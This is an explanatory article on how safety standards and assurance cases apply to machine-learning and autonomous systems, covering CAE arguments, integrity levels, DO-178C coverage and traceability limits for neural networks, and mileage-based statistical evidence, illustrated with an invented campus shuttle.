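# Standards for assuring machine-learning and autonomous systems: what is missing and what they can contribute

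## What do standards contribute to showing that a system is safe?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system or a car's brakes. Most such systems now depend on software. Before one goes into service, its maker usually has to persuade someone else, such as a regulator, customer or independent assessor, that it is safe enough. Engineers call this work assurance. For software, a common method is standards-based justification, in which the developers pick a recognised, published standard for how to specify, write, test and document this kind of software, and show that they followed it.

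Engineers developed this method for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning (ML), a training procedure instead adjusts a program's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the program performs well on example data. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished program applies. Driverless vehicles and other autonomous systems, which act without a person continuously in control, rely heavily on ML components. Few standards cover these components, and the older standards depend on engineers being able to read and check the design.

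In an invented example, a small electric shuttle carries passengers around a university campus at up to 15 km/h. A neural network detects pedestrians in the shuttle's camera images, and a separate controller applies the brakes when the network detects someone ahead. The operator needs good grounds for believing that the network will detect people reliably enough.

### Which documents bind

People use "guidance" for documents of very different force. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes the British nuclear industry, which has most of the kinds. Legal duties rank highest. To comply with its licence conditions, a nuclear operator must produce a safety case, a documented argument that its plant is safe. The conditions set goals and leave the means to the operator. The regulator's Safety Assessment Principles rank next. They set out what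 assessors should look for and call for "appropriate standards" in software development. The operator might then turn to IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, to a nuclear standard such as IEC 61513, or to its own internal standard, typically adapted from an international one.

Only the licence conditions bind the operator outright. A standard is published by a body such as ISO or IEC after committees of experts agree on the text, and following it is voluntary unless a law, a licence or a contract requires it. Regulators' guidance is not law, but a company that departs from it should expect to have to explain why. A company policy binds the company's own staff, and the company can rewrite it.

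Standards bodies also publish documents with less authority than standards. ISO issues a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or when its committees have not reached the agreement needed for a full standard. ISO (2025), on health software, is an example. A technical report only provides information. The report on space software from the European standards bodies, CEN/CLC (2021), helps engineers choose methods for assessing dependability and safety. It adopts an ECSS handbook, *Software dependability and safety* (2017), whose foreword describes the contents as descriptions and recommendations that support the actual standards.

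### Three ways to justify a system

Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, present three ways to justify a system's safety as a triangle. A developer can show compliance with accepted standards, argue directly for claims about how the system behaves, or investigate its known potential vulnerabilities. Most real justifications combine these approaches.

For the shuttle, compliance would produce a folder containing the requirements, coding rules, design review minutes, test plans and perhaps an assessor's certificate. This approach works well in stable fields where long experience supports the recommended practice. Its basic weakness, according to Guerra and Sheridan, is that good tools and methods do not necessarily lead to any particular level of reliability, and that engineers often cannot justify a link between the prescribed techniques and the failure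 rate. The shuttle's detector could still miss people who crouch by the kerb even if the folder were complete.

Behavioural justification concerns the detector itself. The evidence might be the share of pedestrians it misses in footage from the campus, or trials in which dummies slide out from behind parked vans. In *Understanding, assessing and justifying I&C systems using Claims, Arguments and Evidence*, Guerra (2014) lists the attributes that she and a colleague used to justify a programmable chip in a British nuclear plant, among them timing, accuracy, tolerance of abnormal inputs and recovery from failure. These attributes apply easily to the detector. Timing, for example, covers how soon it reports a person who steps out, and tolerance of abnormal inputs covers what happens when there is mud on the lens.

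Vulnerability analysis works from the bottom up, looking for weaknesses whether or not they have yet caused harm. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) did some of this on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program that a shuttle might well contain. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many calls after which the program does not check that the returned data are valid. Without those checks, the program could load wrong but plausible weights into the network, and the shuttle would drive off normally with a worse detector. These preliminary results concern the conventional code around the network and do not show whether the network has learned to recognise a pedestrian.

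Records of how a system was developed matter because test results have to be matched to the version that was tested. Guerra and Sheridan describe a composite case from their own assessments, in which the manufacturer of a "smart" sensor had worked haphazardly, without configuration management (a reliable record of which version is which). The sensor's test results looked promising, but the assessors had trouble connecting them to the right version of the instrument. For the shuttle, an excellent miss rate in March is of little use if nobody can say whether the network now on board is the one from March. The British nuclear regulator expects both excellent production and independent checks of the product, and *Common position* (2015), a document from European nuclear regulators, treats it as widely accepted that assessing software takes more than testing the finished code.

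### How much is enough

Standards also give engineers a way to decide how much work a system needs. They do this with integrity levels, which set how rigorous development must be according to how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4), ISO 26262 for cars has ASIL A to D, and civil aviation has design assurance levels (DAL) from E up to A. SIL 1 is a modest requirement. In Guerra and Sheridan's figures, it allows the safety function to fail between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed. The standard then assigns techniques to each level, so an engineer who knows the level knows roughly what to do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such standard exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so developers have to decide for themselves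 how much assurance is enough.

Any safety claim also needs an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. The shuttle's ODD might be the campus roads from dawn to dusk, in no more than light rain, at 15 km/h or less. The TIGARS project was a British and Japanese study of autonomous road vehicles. In its report, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) expect very different functions and levels of performance from a low-speed vehicle in a restricted environment and an automated chauffeur on a motorway. Evidence from one ODD does not transfer to another without further argument.

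Someone must then set the acceptance criterion, the threshold at which the evidence counts as sufficient. Suppose the shuttle's operator will accept one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. A campus shuttle could collect the roughly 30,000 encounters needed to show with 95% confidence that this criterion is met, provided that the detector misses no pedestrians and the encounters are independent and typical of the route.

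Other criteria are far out of reach of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, work through the figures. For airliners the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. American road traffic has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and since the public is unlikely to forgive machines as readily as drivers, they report wide acceptance of a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than that. At 25 mph, 100 times better comes to roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the figure for aircraft. (Their own conversion, of one death per billion miles into 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, looks like a slip: a billion miles at that speed takes 40 million hours, which makes the rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.)

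If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* is about even. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Aircraft makers can rely on less testing because they also know how the system was developed. If they are already 95% confident that careful development has left no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that ML components can justify such prior confidence, because it comes from understanding the design.

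### Assurance cases

Records, tests and code analysis justify a conclusion about a system only when someone explains why they support it. An assurance case gives that explanation as a structured argument, with evidence, that the system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is one notation and method for writing such cases. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue in practice, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published an approach to software assessment built on CAE.

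A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false. Evidence is what the developers observed or recorded, such as a test report. An argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, or why several sub-claims together support a larger one. A side claim justifies the inference from the evidence or sub-claims to the claim they support, usually by stating something that people would otherwise take for granted.

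To keep the steps disciplined, CAE allows five types, or "blocks", which its developers identified by analysing real safety cases. The shuttle could use all of them:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The detector is safe" becomes "within the ODD, the detector misses at most one in 10,000 pedestrians who are within 10 metres".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. A claim about the shuttle's emergency stop becomes separate claims about the camera, the network and the brake controller.
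- **Substitution** swaps the object of the claim for an equivalent one, as when a claim about the network on the shuttle rests on a claim about an identical copy in the laboratory.
- **Calculation or proof** computes a value. At 15 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle stops in about 5 metres.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to the evidence for it.

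A small case built on the last of these needs four nodes. An ellipse at the top of the page holds the main claim, that the detector misses at most one in 10,000 pedestrians within 10 metres. A rounded box below it holds the argument that a long enough run of test encounters without a miss supports a claim about the miss rate. A rectangle below that holds the evidence, a report of 30,000 recorded encounters in which the detector missed nobody. A second ellipse, beside the argument, holds the side claim that the recordings represent the people and conditions the shuttle will meet. Arrows run from the evidence and the side claim to the argument, and from the argument to the main claim.

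This case is most likely to fail at the side claim. If the team filmed only around midday, the test report would not support a claim about dusk, even if every figure in it were accurate. Published outlines often omit side claims for brevity. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges doing this and warns that a real application would have to state them explicitly.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, offer a way to catch the midday problem. They want assessors to ask how probable the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence that they recommend is

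(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

If a good detector would pass the midday test with probability 0.95, and one that fails at dusk would pass it with probability 0.90, the measure is about 0.03, so the test hardly separates the two. Adding footage from dusk, so that the bad detector passes with probability 0.10, raises the measure to about 0.81. These numbers are made up, and the two authors do not usually advise putting numbers on such judgements. Most of the benefit comes from asking whether a bad system would have passed the same test, and assessors can ask the same question about a certificate of compliance.

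Assurance cases have their own problems. People who build a case for their own system tend to find what they hope to find, so *Assurance 2.0* requires the case to include a search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. Confidence in the conclusion also falls as the number of steps grows. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. It had only seven components, far fewer than a full case, yet 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every component. They assumed that the components were independent and that the conclusion needed all of them, so a case with several separate lines of argument might do better.

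### The claim that standards will have an indirect role

In the 2019 article that reported the YOLO faults, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that it is difficult to rely solely on standards for autonomous systems, given "the lack of validated standards, policies, and guidance for such novel technologies". They also thought that "drive to safety", the strategy of accumulating trial miles until the record is enough to show safety, was unlikely to succeed alone, particularly once security threats are considered. They expected forthcoming standards to eventually have an "important, yet indirect role" in justifying a system's behaviour. But they said the main effort should go into arguing for the behaviour directly, in CAE form, with compliance as one source of evidence among several.

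Bishop and colleagues had already classed compliance with safety standards as a qualitative argument, one that rests on rules with an "indirect" link to the attributes people want. Other things being equal, they preferred proof, then statistics, then compliance.

In the TIGARS report, which comes from the same project and largely the same people, Bloomfield and colleagues write more bluntly that for ML components "it is not possible to rely on standards", and that relying on them is "also questionable at a system level". The shuttle's operator therefore could not base the case for the detector's safety on a standard, and would have weak justification for basing the case for the whole vehicle on one. But the report adds that standards matter for defining and spreading good practice and for shared terms and concepts. If the network's developer, the shuttle's builder and the university's insurer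 each mean something different by "operational design domain", none of them can check the others' claims.

These statements come from four people who know the field well but are not neutral about the remedy. All four worked at Adelard, a consultancy that helped to develop CAE and advises companies on assurance, and the company's web page, *Autonomy*, repeats the passage almost word for word. The 2019 article also states the lack of validated standards in its introduction without reviewing the standards individually, and it never defines "validated". More standards have been published since. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) counts ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, among the documents that promote assurance cases. Such standards make the choice between compliance and direct argument less stark, because a developer who complies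 with them also has to produce the argument.

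## Why do existing safety standards not fit machine learning?

The main software safety standards took shape before machine learning came into wide use. DO-178C, published in 2011, covers aircraft software, part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software in industrial equipment, and part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software in cars. All three rely on much the same reasoning. Engineers write down what the software must do, turn these requirements into a design and then into code, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They then test the program against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran. If every step is sound, an assessor has good reason to believe that the program does what the requirements say and nothing else.

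This works well for software like the campus shuttle's brake controller. One requirement might read: "When the detector reports a person within 10 metres, the controller shall command full braking within 0.1 seconds." A programmer writes a line that compares the reported distance with 10, and a tester tries 9.9 and 10.1 metres. An assessor could follow all of this in a few minutes. The pedestrian detector also contains code, but its behaviour comes from its weights, so an assessor can't follow most of the chain.

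### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

Engineers can state only part of the requirement "detect pedestrians" exactly. The operator's acceptance criterion of one miss in 10,000 encounters sets how often the detector may fail, but it doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A requirements writer could list people in wheelchairs, children on scooters and someone carrying a mattress, but would never finish the list and could not turn any entry into pixel values. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a conference talk by leaders of an aviation standards group, gives pedestrian detection as its example of a problem that is difficult to specify.

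*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that finds the runway in camera images, which raises the same difficulty. No text or model can define every way a runway might look across different sensors, weather and light. Engineers instead collect images, perhaps millions, and assume that the data will supply the rest of the requirement. They then have to describe the ODD thoroughly and show that the images represent it.

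Reviewers cannot check a set of images the way they check a page of text. If the shuttle's training footage contains no wheelchair users, the detector has no examples of them to learn from, and nobody reading the requirements document will notice. The open questions listed by Gabreau and colleagues include how datasets might contribute to a specification and how to verify requirements on data.

### Weights that trace to no requirement

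DO-178C requires engineers to trace the links between requirements and code in both directions. They must show that every requirement has code to implement it, and that every line of code has a requirement to justify it, so that the program contains no unrequested functions.

Training might set one of the detector's weights to 0.037 because that value helped reduce the error on the training images, and no requirement would explain it. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through DO-178C objective by objective. They concluded that engineers have no practical way to match such values to functions, so a developer cannot meet the traceability objectives for a trained model.

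This matters most for behaviour that nobody intended. If most of the people near the road in the shuttle's footage are grounds staff in high-visibility vests, the network may come to rely on the vests. A reviewer of a conventional program would see that rule as a line of code and ask where it came from, but in the network it is spread over thousands of weights that look like all the others. Vidot and colleagues attribute unintended behaviour to causes such as biased or mislabelled data, and say that the usual development activities cannot measure or prevent it.

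### Tests and the inputs nobody tried

Conventional tests are informative partly because engineers can read the code. If the code shows that a brake controller treats every distance under 10 metres alike, and the controller responds correctly at 9.9 and 10.1 metres, testers don't need to try 4.37 metres. They can sort the inputs into a few groups and test a few from each.

Testers have no such basis for grouping the detector's inputs. If it finds a woman standing 8 metres away, nothing a tester can read in the weights implies that it would also find her under an umbrella, or an hour later with the sun behind her. A large, representative sample can still support a claim about the average miss rate, as with the shuttle's 30,000 encounters. But that claim is a statistical one about a population of inputs, whereas the tests in DO-178C check individual requirements.

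Mathematical proof does not solve the problem either. Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) describe techniques for checking that a classifier's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly, but point out that nobody can list in advance all the inputs that would need this check. Techniques that prove broader properties need a precise specification, which does not exist for perception.

### What code coverage was meant to show

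After running the tests that the requirements call for, engineers measure which parts of the code those tests executed. DO-178C uses three measures, with the strictest reserved for the most critical software:

- Statement coverage means that every statement has run.
- Decision coverage means that every yes-or-no decision has also gone both ways.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that the tests have also shown each condition within a decision changing the outcome by itself.

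Suppose the controller brakes if a person is near and the shuttle is moving, or if a passenger presses the emergency button. Those three conditions have eight combinations, and MC/DC needs at least four tests.

Engineers collect these figures to find behaviour that the requirements don't mention. For example, a programmer might leave in a branch that disables the brakes in a "workshop mode". If no requirement mentions the mode, no requirements-based test enters the branch, and the coverage tool reports that the branch never ran. Someone then has to remove the branch or add the missing requirement and test. The method works because different behaviour in conventional code usually sits in different branches.

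Now take one layer of a neural network, with 20 units. The program for it is short:

```
for each of the 20 units:
    total = bias
    for each input:
        total = total + weight × input
    if total > 0: output = total
    otherwise:    output = 0
```

An image that switches some units on (a total above zero) and others off runs every line and takes the decision both ways. If the first image switches all 20 on, a second can supply the missing case. Because the decision has only one condition, these tests also satisfy MC/DC, the strictest measure, so the developers reach 100% coverage with one or two images. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the developers of DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, who reached 100% code coverage in practice with a single randomly chosen input.

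The layer computes a different formula for each pattern of on and off units. With 20 or more inputs, and a camera supplies far more, 20 units can produce up to 2²⁰ patterns, or 1,048,576. The tests have covered one or two of them. At one pattern per millisecond, testing them all would take under 18 minutes, but testing the maximum for 100 units would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Real detectors have many more than 100 units.

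Counting patterns of units instead of lines of code would not restore the old check. An engineer can read an unexecuted branch called "workshop mode" and judge whether it belongs there, but an untested pattern of units has no name and no requirement to compare it with. Researchers have proposed new coverage measures for neural networks, though in 2022 Dmitriev and colleagues thought these were often still at an early stage.

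### Integrity levels and tables of techniques

The tables in which IEC 61508 assigns techniques to each SIL follow the steps of conventional software development. They do not cover steps such as labelling images and training, which are needed to develop a neural network. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why new tables would be hard to write. Techniques for AI at a given SIL ought to be as effective as the techniques for conventional software at the same SIL, but the standard gives no measure of how effective those are. Its failure-rate targets apply to random hardware faults. It treats all software faults as systematic, meaning built into the design, and relies on the listed techniques to deal with them.

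If the committee applied the numerical targets to networks anyway, the networks could not meet the strictest ones. A SIL 4 function may fail between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the times it is needed. Adler and Klaes put the usual misclassification rate for common tasks at between one in 1,000 and one in ten, which corresponds to SIL 2 at best. These are rough figures from 2022, and a detector can misread one image without missing the pedestrian, because a camera takes many images as the shuttle approaches. But successive images look much alike, so the detector may well miss the same person repeatedly.

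Another limit of ISO 26262 is that it covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. When the detector misses a man in a dark coat at dusk, all the hardware and code may be working as designed. Car makers have a separate standard for such performance limits, ISO 21448. Its early version already included a warning that higher levels of automation might need additional measures.

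### The aviation industry's list of concerns

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint group (SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114) to write standards for AI in aviation. By early 2021 the group had more than 500 members, including people from aircraft makers, their suppliers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

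The group began by reviewing the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both in aircraft and on the ground. It published the review in spring 2021 under two numbers. AIR6988 is SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and ER-022 is EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The document provides information and sets no requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise its main concerns:

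- Existing standards do not address specifications made of data, or the uncertainty that comes with probabilistic methods.
- When data define a model, developers struggle to capture requirements, trace them and represent the design explicitly.
- Training data may be incomplete, incorrect or unrepresentative, and the gaps can lead to unintended behaviour.
- Conventional checks are poor at predicting and detecting unintended behaviour.
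- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
- Conventional systems have to work with components whose performance engineers can describe only in probabilities.

On the shuttle, the last concern arises between the detector and the brakes. The controller's requirement is written in terms of "a person within 10 metres", but the detector may give "person" a score of 0.62. Someone has to choose the score at which the shuttle brakes. If it is too high, the shuttle may hit people, and if it is too low, the shuttle will keep stopping for shadows and throwing standing passengers about.

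*Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, a trade press article by Warwick, reported that the group had found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues say more mildly that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Their wording better fits the group's later draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which keeps the existing software and hardware standards for building the trained model into an aircraft.

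The group formed to write a new standard, so it was hardly neutral about whether aviation needed one. EUROCAE's announcement says the review was to establish "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", which assumes that they cannot. The survey with the runway example is not an independent check either, because one of its authors, Gabreau, co-chaired WG-114. Dmitriev and colleagues provide better support. They wanted to show that the existing standards could work for less critical systems, but still found that traceability, coverage and the review of trained models did not fit.

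### Learning and autonomy are different problems

The difficulties with requirements, weights and coverage come from learning rather than autonomy. They would all remain if the shuttle had a driver and the detector only sounded a warning. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines autonomy without reference to learning. London's Docklands Light Railway has long operated autonomously with a good safety record. Its surroundings are simple because barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains.

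Autonomy removes the person who deals with situations the designers did not foresee. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, observe that people are good at pursuing goals that nobody has fully defined. Someone asked to drive from York to London will work out on the way how to deal with a fallen tree or a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement. The designers of a driverless vehicle must provide for such events in advance. Even an ordinary failure, such as a loss of power or communications, is harder to handle with nobody on board.

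McDermid and colleagues consider decision-making by machines the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems, with machine learning an important second. They recommend looking separately for errors in how the system perceives its surroundings and for decisions that would be wrong even if its perception were perfect. A shuttle that correctly identifies an ambulance behind it but stays put in the middle of a narrow lane has made the second kind of error. The ranking probably depends on the system. The campus shuttle mostly has to stop when someone is in front of it, so its detector matters more than its decisions. A taxi that has to judge when to cross a solid line to get past a parked van needs both accurate detection and good decisions.

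Engineers who follow the older standards can often rely on a person to deal with some of the risk, but a driverless shuttle has no driver to read a warning or take the wheel. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, designers first remove hazards where they can, then add protection such as a light barrier that stops the machine, and finally warn the user about any remaining risks. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard partly by how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

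Simple protective measures can make up for some of this. A shuttle that travels slowly and stops for any obstacle may be acceptable on a campus. Elsewhere, such caution can make a machine too slow to be useful, so designers want safety functions that adapt to the situation, for instance by steering around a person instead of stopping. Adler and Klaes explain that these functions depend on many assumptions about the surroundings, and that engineers cannot foresee every relevant case in an open environment. A function may then be unsafe even when it acts as specified, and even if programmers wrote it entirely by hand. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

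The two problems make each other worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses one person in 1,000 and an attentive driver would fail to notice one in 100 of those. Together they miss one in 100,000, but the detector alone misses one in 1,000. Drivers often pay less attention once a machine is helping them, which would narrow the gap, but an error rate that is tolerable in a warning system may still be far too high in a vehicle that drives itself.

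### What still applies

Much of what existing aviation standards require still applies to machine learning. Dmitriev and colleagues found that developers of ML software can meet DO-178C's objectives for planning, quality assurance and configuration control at any level of criticality, though they have to extend configuration control to large datasets. For the shuttle, the records should identify the exact images and settings used to produce the network on board. The system-level standard, ARP4754A, also applies because it treats components as black boxes. The hardware standard, DO-254, applies too, but it has no specific objectives for the off-the-shelf graphics processors that developers often use to run networks. Chips with many cores pose a separate certification challenge.

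The older standards also suit the conventional code around a network. The 2019 analysis of the YOLO vision software supports using them there, because Bloomfield and colleagues used an ordinary method to find ordinary programming errors, including memory leaks, unchecked data and possible divisions by zero. Not all of these would matter to every user. The memory leaks could cause crashes or corrupt data. Some of the possible divisions by zero are in the function that calculates the network's "cost", the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and would cause trouble mainly if a vehicle continued to train its network while in service.

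YOLO is written in C, which has good analysis tools, including mature ones that can prove a program free of certain run-time errors. Much ML software uses Python, which had little to match them in 2019. Python did have tools that checked code for type errors and suspicious constructions, so Bloomfield and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that no static analysis tools existed for the language.

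Engineers need to take care where the conventional and learned parts meet. They usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the vehicle, perhaps by storing each weight with fewer digits. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle differences between the two versions. Checking the software and hardware separately does not reveal all of these differences, so engineers have to compare the converted model with the original after integrating it.

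### Is a neural network just software?

Aviation has certified programs with data files for years, and DO-178C has rules for such files, which include configuration tables and databases. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a trained network's weights as this kind of file, but rejected the idea because a developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a small table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

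They then make a better case for the old standards at Level D, the second-lowest of aviation's design assurance levels, which covers software whose failure would have only minor effects. In their proposed process, the developer trains the network in advance, freezes it, and treats the finished model as a very detailed design from which programmers write the code. The developer can then meet every applicable Level D objective. According to Vidot and colleagues, the law need not change either, since European rules require only that a system safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions.

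The argument is sound, but it depends on Level D being undemanding. Only nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives apply at that level. The objectives for detailed design and structural coverage are not among them, so the developer never has to attempt the steps that fail. Treating the model as the design also means that code which faithfully reproduces a bad detector agrees with its design. Only tests against the top-level requirements could reveal the problem, and how well they work depends on the quality of those requirements and the choice of test inputs.

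Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has taken a Level D network through the American process. The network suggests efficient cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company and the FAA used a procedure for novel cases to agree on how to show compliance. Collins had to describe the network's ODD, its training data and the trained model's performance, so even at this level the regulator wanted evidence specific to machine learning. The shuttle's detector replaces a driver's eyesight, and its failure could kill someone. An equivalent function in an aircraft would be assigned a level well above D, at which the traceability and coverage objectives apply.

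## What would make a standard "validated"?

When Bloomfield and colleagues complained in 2019 that autonomous systems lacked "validated standards", they did not say what validation would involve. Suppose a committee publishes a standard for pedestrian detectors like the shuttle's, and one clause requires training images that "adequately represent the operating conditions". People might call the standard validated for any of four reasons:

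- Experts agree on it. The committee has argued over the text, voted and published.
- Developers can apply it. A team has tried it on a real detector and produced everything it requires at a tolerable cost.
- Assessors apply it consistently. Three assessors who receive the same folder reach the same verdict on whether the images are adequate.
- Following it makes systems safer. Detectors built to the standard miss fewer people than they otherwise would.

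Only the last is validation in the strong sense, and the others don't imply it. A clause requiring engineers to keep the images in blue folders could be approved unanimously, be easy to comply with and have assessors always agree on whether it was met, without making the shuttle any safer.

Even "safer" needs defining. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, organised a 2014 workshop on how to test software safety standards. In their report, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they found no widely agreed definition of a standard that "works". Such a standard might reduce uncertainty about a system's safety, prevent particular mistakes, teach developers good practice, keep out developers who lack it, or give certifiers a reason to withhold approval until a design improves. DO-178C is also meant mainly to ensure that software does what its requirements say, and leaves the safety analysis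 behind those requirements to other documents. A study that counted coding errors would test whether DO-178C achieves its main purpose, but might reveal little about accidents.

### What is known about the older standards

Aviation has the best record. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted much the same of a world fleet of more than 22,000 jets. (DO-178B is the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C.) But in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The crashes fit a pattern Daniels had already described, in which software correctly implements requirements that prove unsafe in unforeseen circumstances.

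A good safety record does not show that the standard produced it, and Rushby lists other possible causes. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later rules. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. Relatively few companies build the systems, most with long experience, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. He concludes that DO-178B seems effective, probably because its prescriptions are sound and people follow them diligently, but perhaps also because of safety culture, experience and conservatism. A start-up that followed every clause of DO-178C for its shuttle would not gain that culture, experience or conservatism by doing so.

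Daniels worries that if nobody knows why DO-178B works, a company trying to cut costs could drop the step that matters most. He found no public data on the defect rate that Level A software achieves, or on whether defect rates differ between the five levels.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a National Research Council expert committee, describes one study that did compare two of the levels. It analyzed aircraft software certified at Level A, the highest, or at Level B. The analysts found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and related to safety. Their measure could detect some differences, because one of the analysts, Andy German, reported clear ones between programming languages, with C the worst.

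By Rushby's count, DO-178B sets 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B, and the main addition at Level A is MC/DC testing. The study therefore tested the value of one technique on software that had already met 65 objectives, so it doesn't show that those 65 achieve nothing. It is still evidence against the assumption behind integrity levels, that a higher level means fewer faults.

The evidence on consistency is old and unfavorable. In a survey NASA published in 1999, 76% of the aviation software specialists who responded acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. The committee partly blamed imprecise wording. One evaluator might be satisfied with a checklist where another documented numerous deficiencies, and DO-178B offered no way to decide between them. The committee said that extra guidance and training for certifiers then improved consistency. But General Aviation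 News (2010) still reported inconsistent interpretation of regulations as the most significant problem in the FAA's approval process, which covers much more than software.

Security standards are easier to test against outcomes, because security failures are common enough to count. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of software products. The evaluation of Windows 2000 cost many millions of dollars and finished about three years after the product's release. Windows Server 2003 had about half as many critical vulnerabilities when it had not yet been evaluated, and Microsoft credited measures such as threat modelling and static analysis during development. A database product with several evaluations had a higher vulnerability rate than one with none. The National Research Council committee saw no evidence that evaluation led to fewer vulnerabilities,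 although most buyers would expect it to. However, the comparisons cover only a few products, and a committee member had taken part in the Microsoft one.

So nobody has validated the older standards in the strong sense either, and the 2019 complaint applies to DO-178C as well as to anything written for machine learning. Compliance may still deserve some weight as prior evidence, but the published data are not enough to determine how much. The DO-178 series does have decades of use in a field that changes slowly, a record that a new ML standard would lack. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby (2007) thought that standards worked well in such fields and were less suitable for novel problems.

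### How many miles without a death?

If nobody can vouch for the standard, the obvious alternative is to watch the system. The amount of watching follows from a short calculation. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *T* miles is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, engineers need a run so long that a system with rate *r* would have got through it cleanly at most one time in 20:

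e^(−*rT*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

The shuttle's 30,000 encounters came from 3/*r*, with *r* at one in 10,000. At 10.9 fatal accidents per billion miles, in line with Bloomfield and Rushby's figure for American roads, 3/*r* is about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published that number in 2016, when no driverless fleet had driven close to that distance.

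One fleet has now driven the 275 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It drove 50 million of those in the previous three months, and at that pace it would have reached 275 million about a week later.

The total is not enough to judge the rate of deaths, because the rule assumes that there were none. One fatal accident raises the requirement to about 4.7/*r*, or 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the vehicles were no worse than the average for all American driving, whereas Waymo's figures come from city streets. Showing that they were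 100 times better, the target that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, would take 27.5 billion miles, or more than 130 years at 200 million miles a year.

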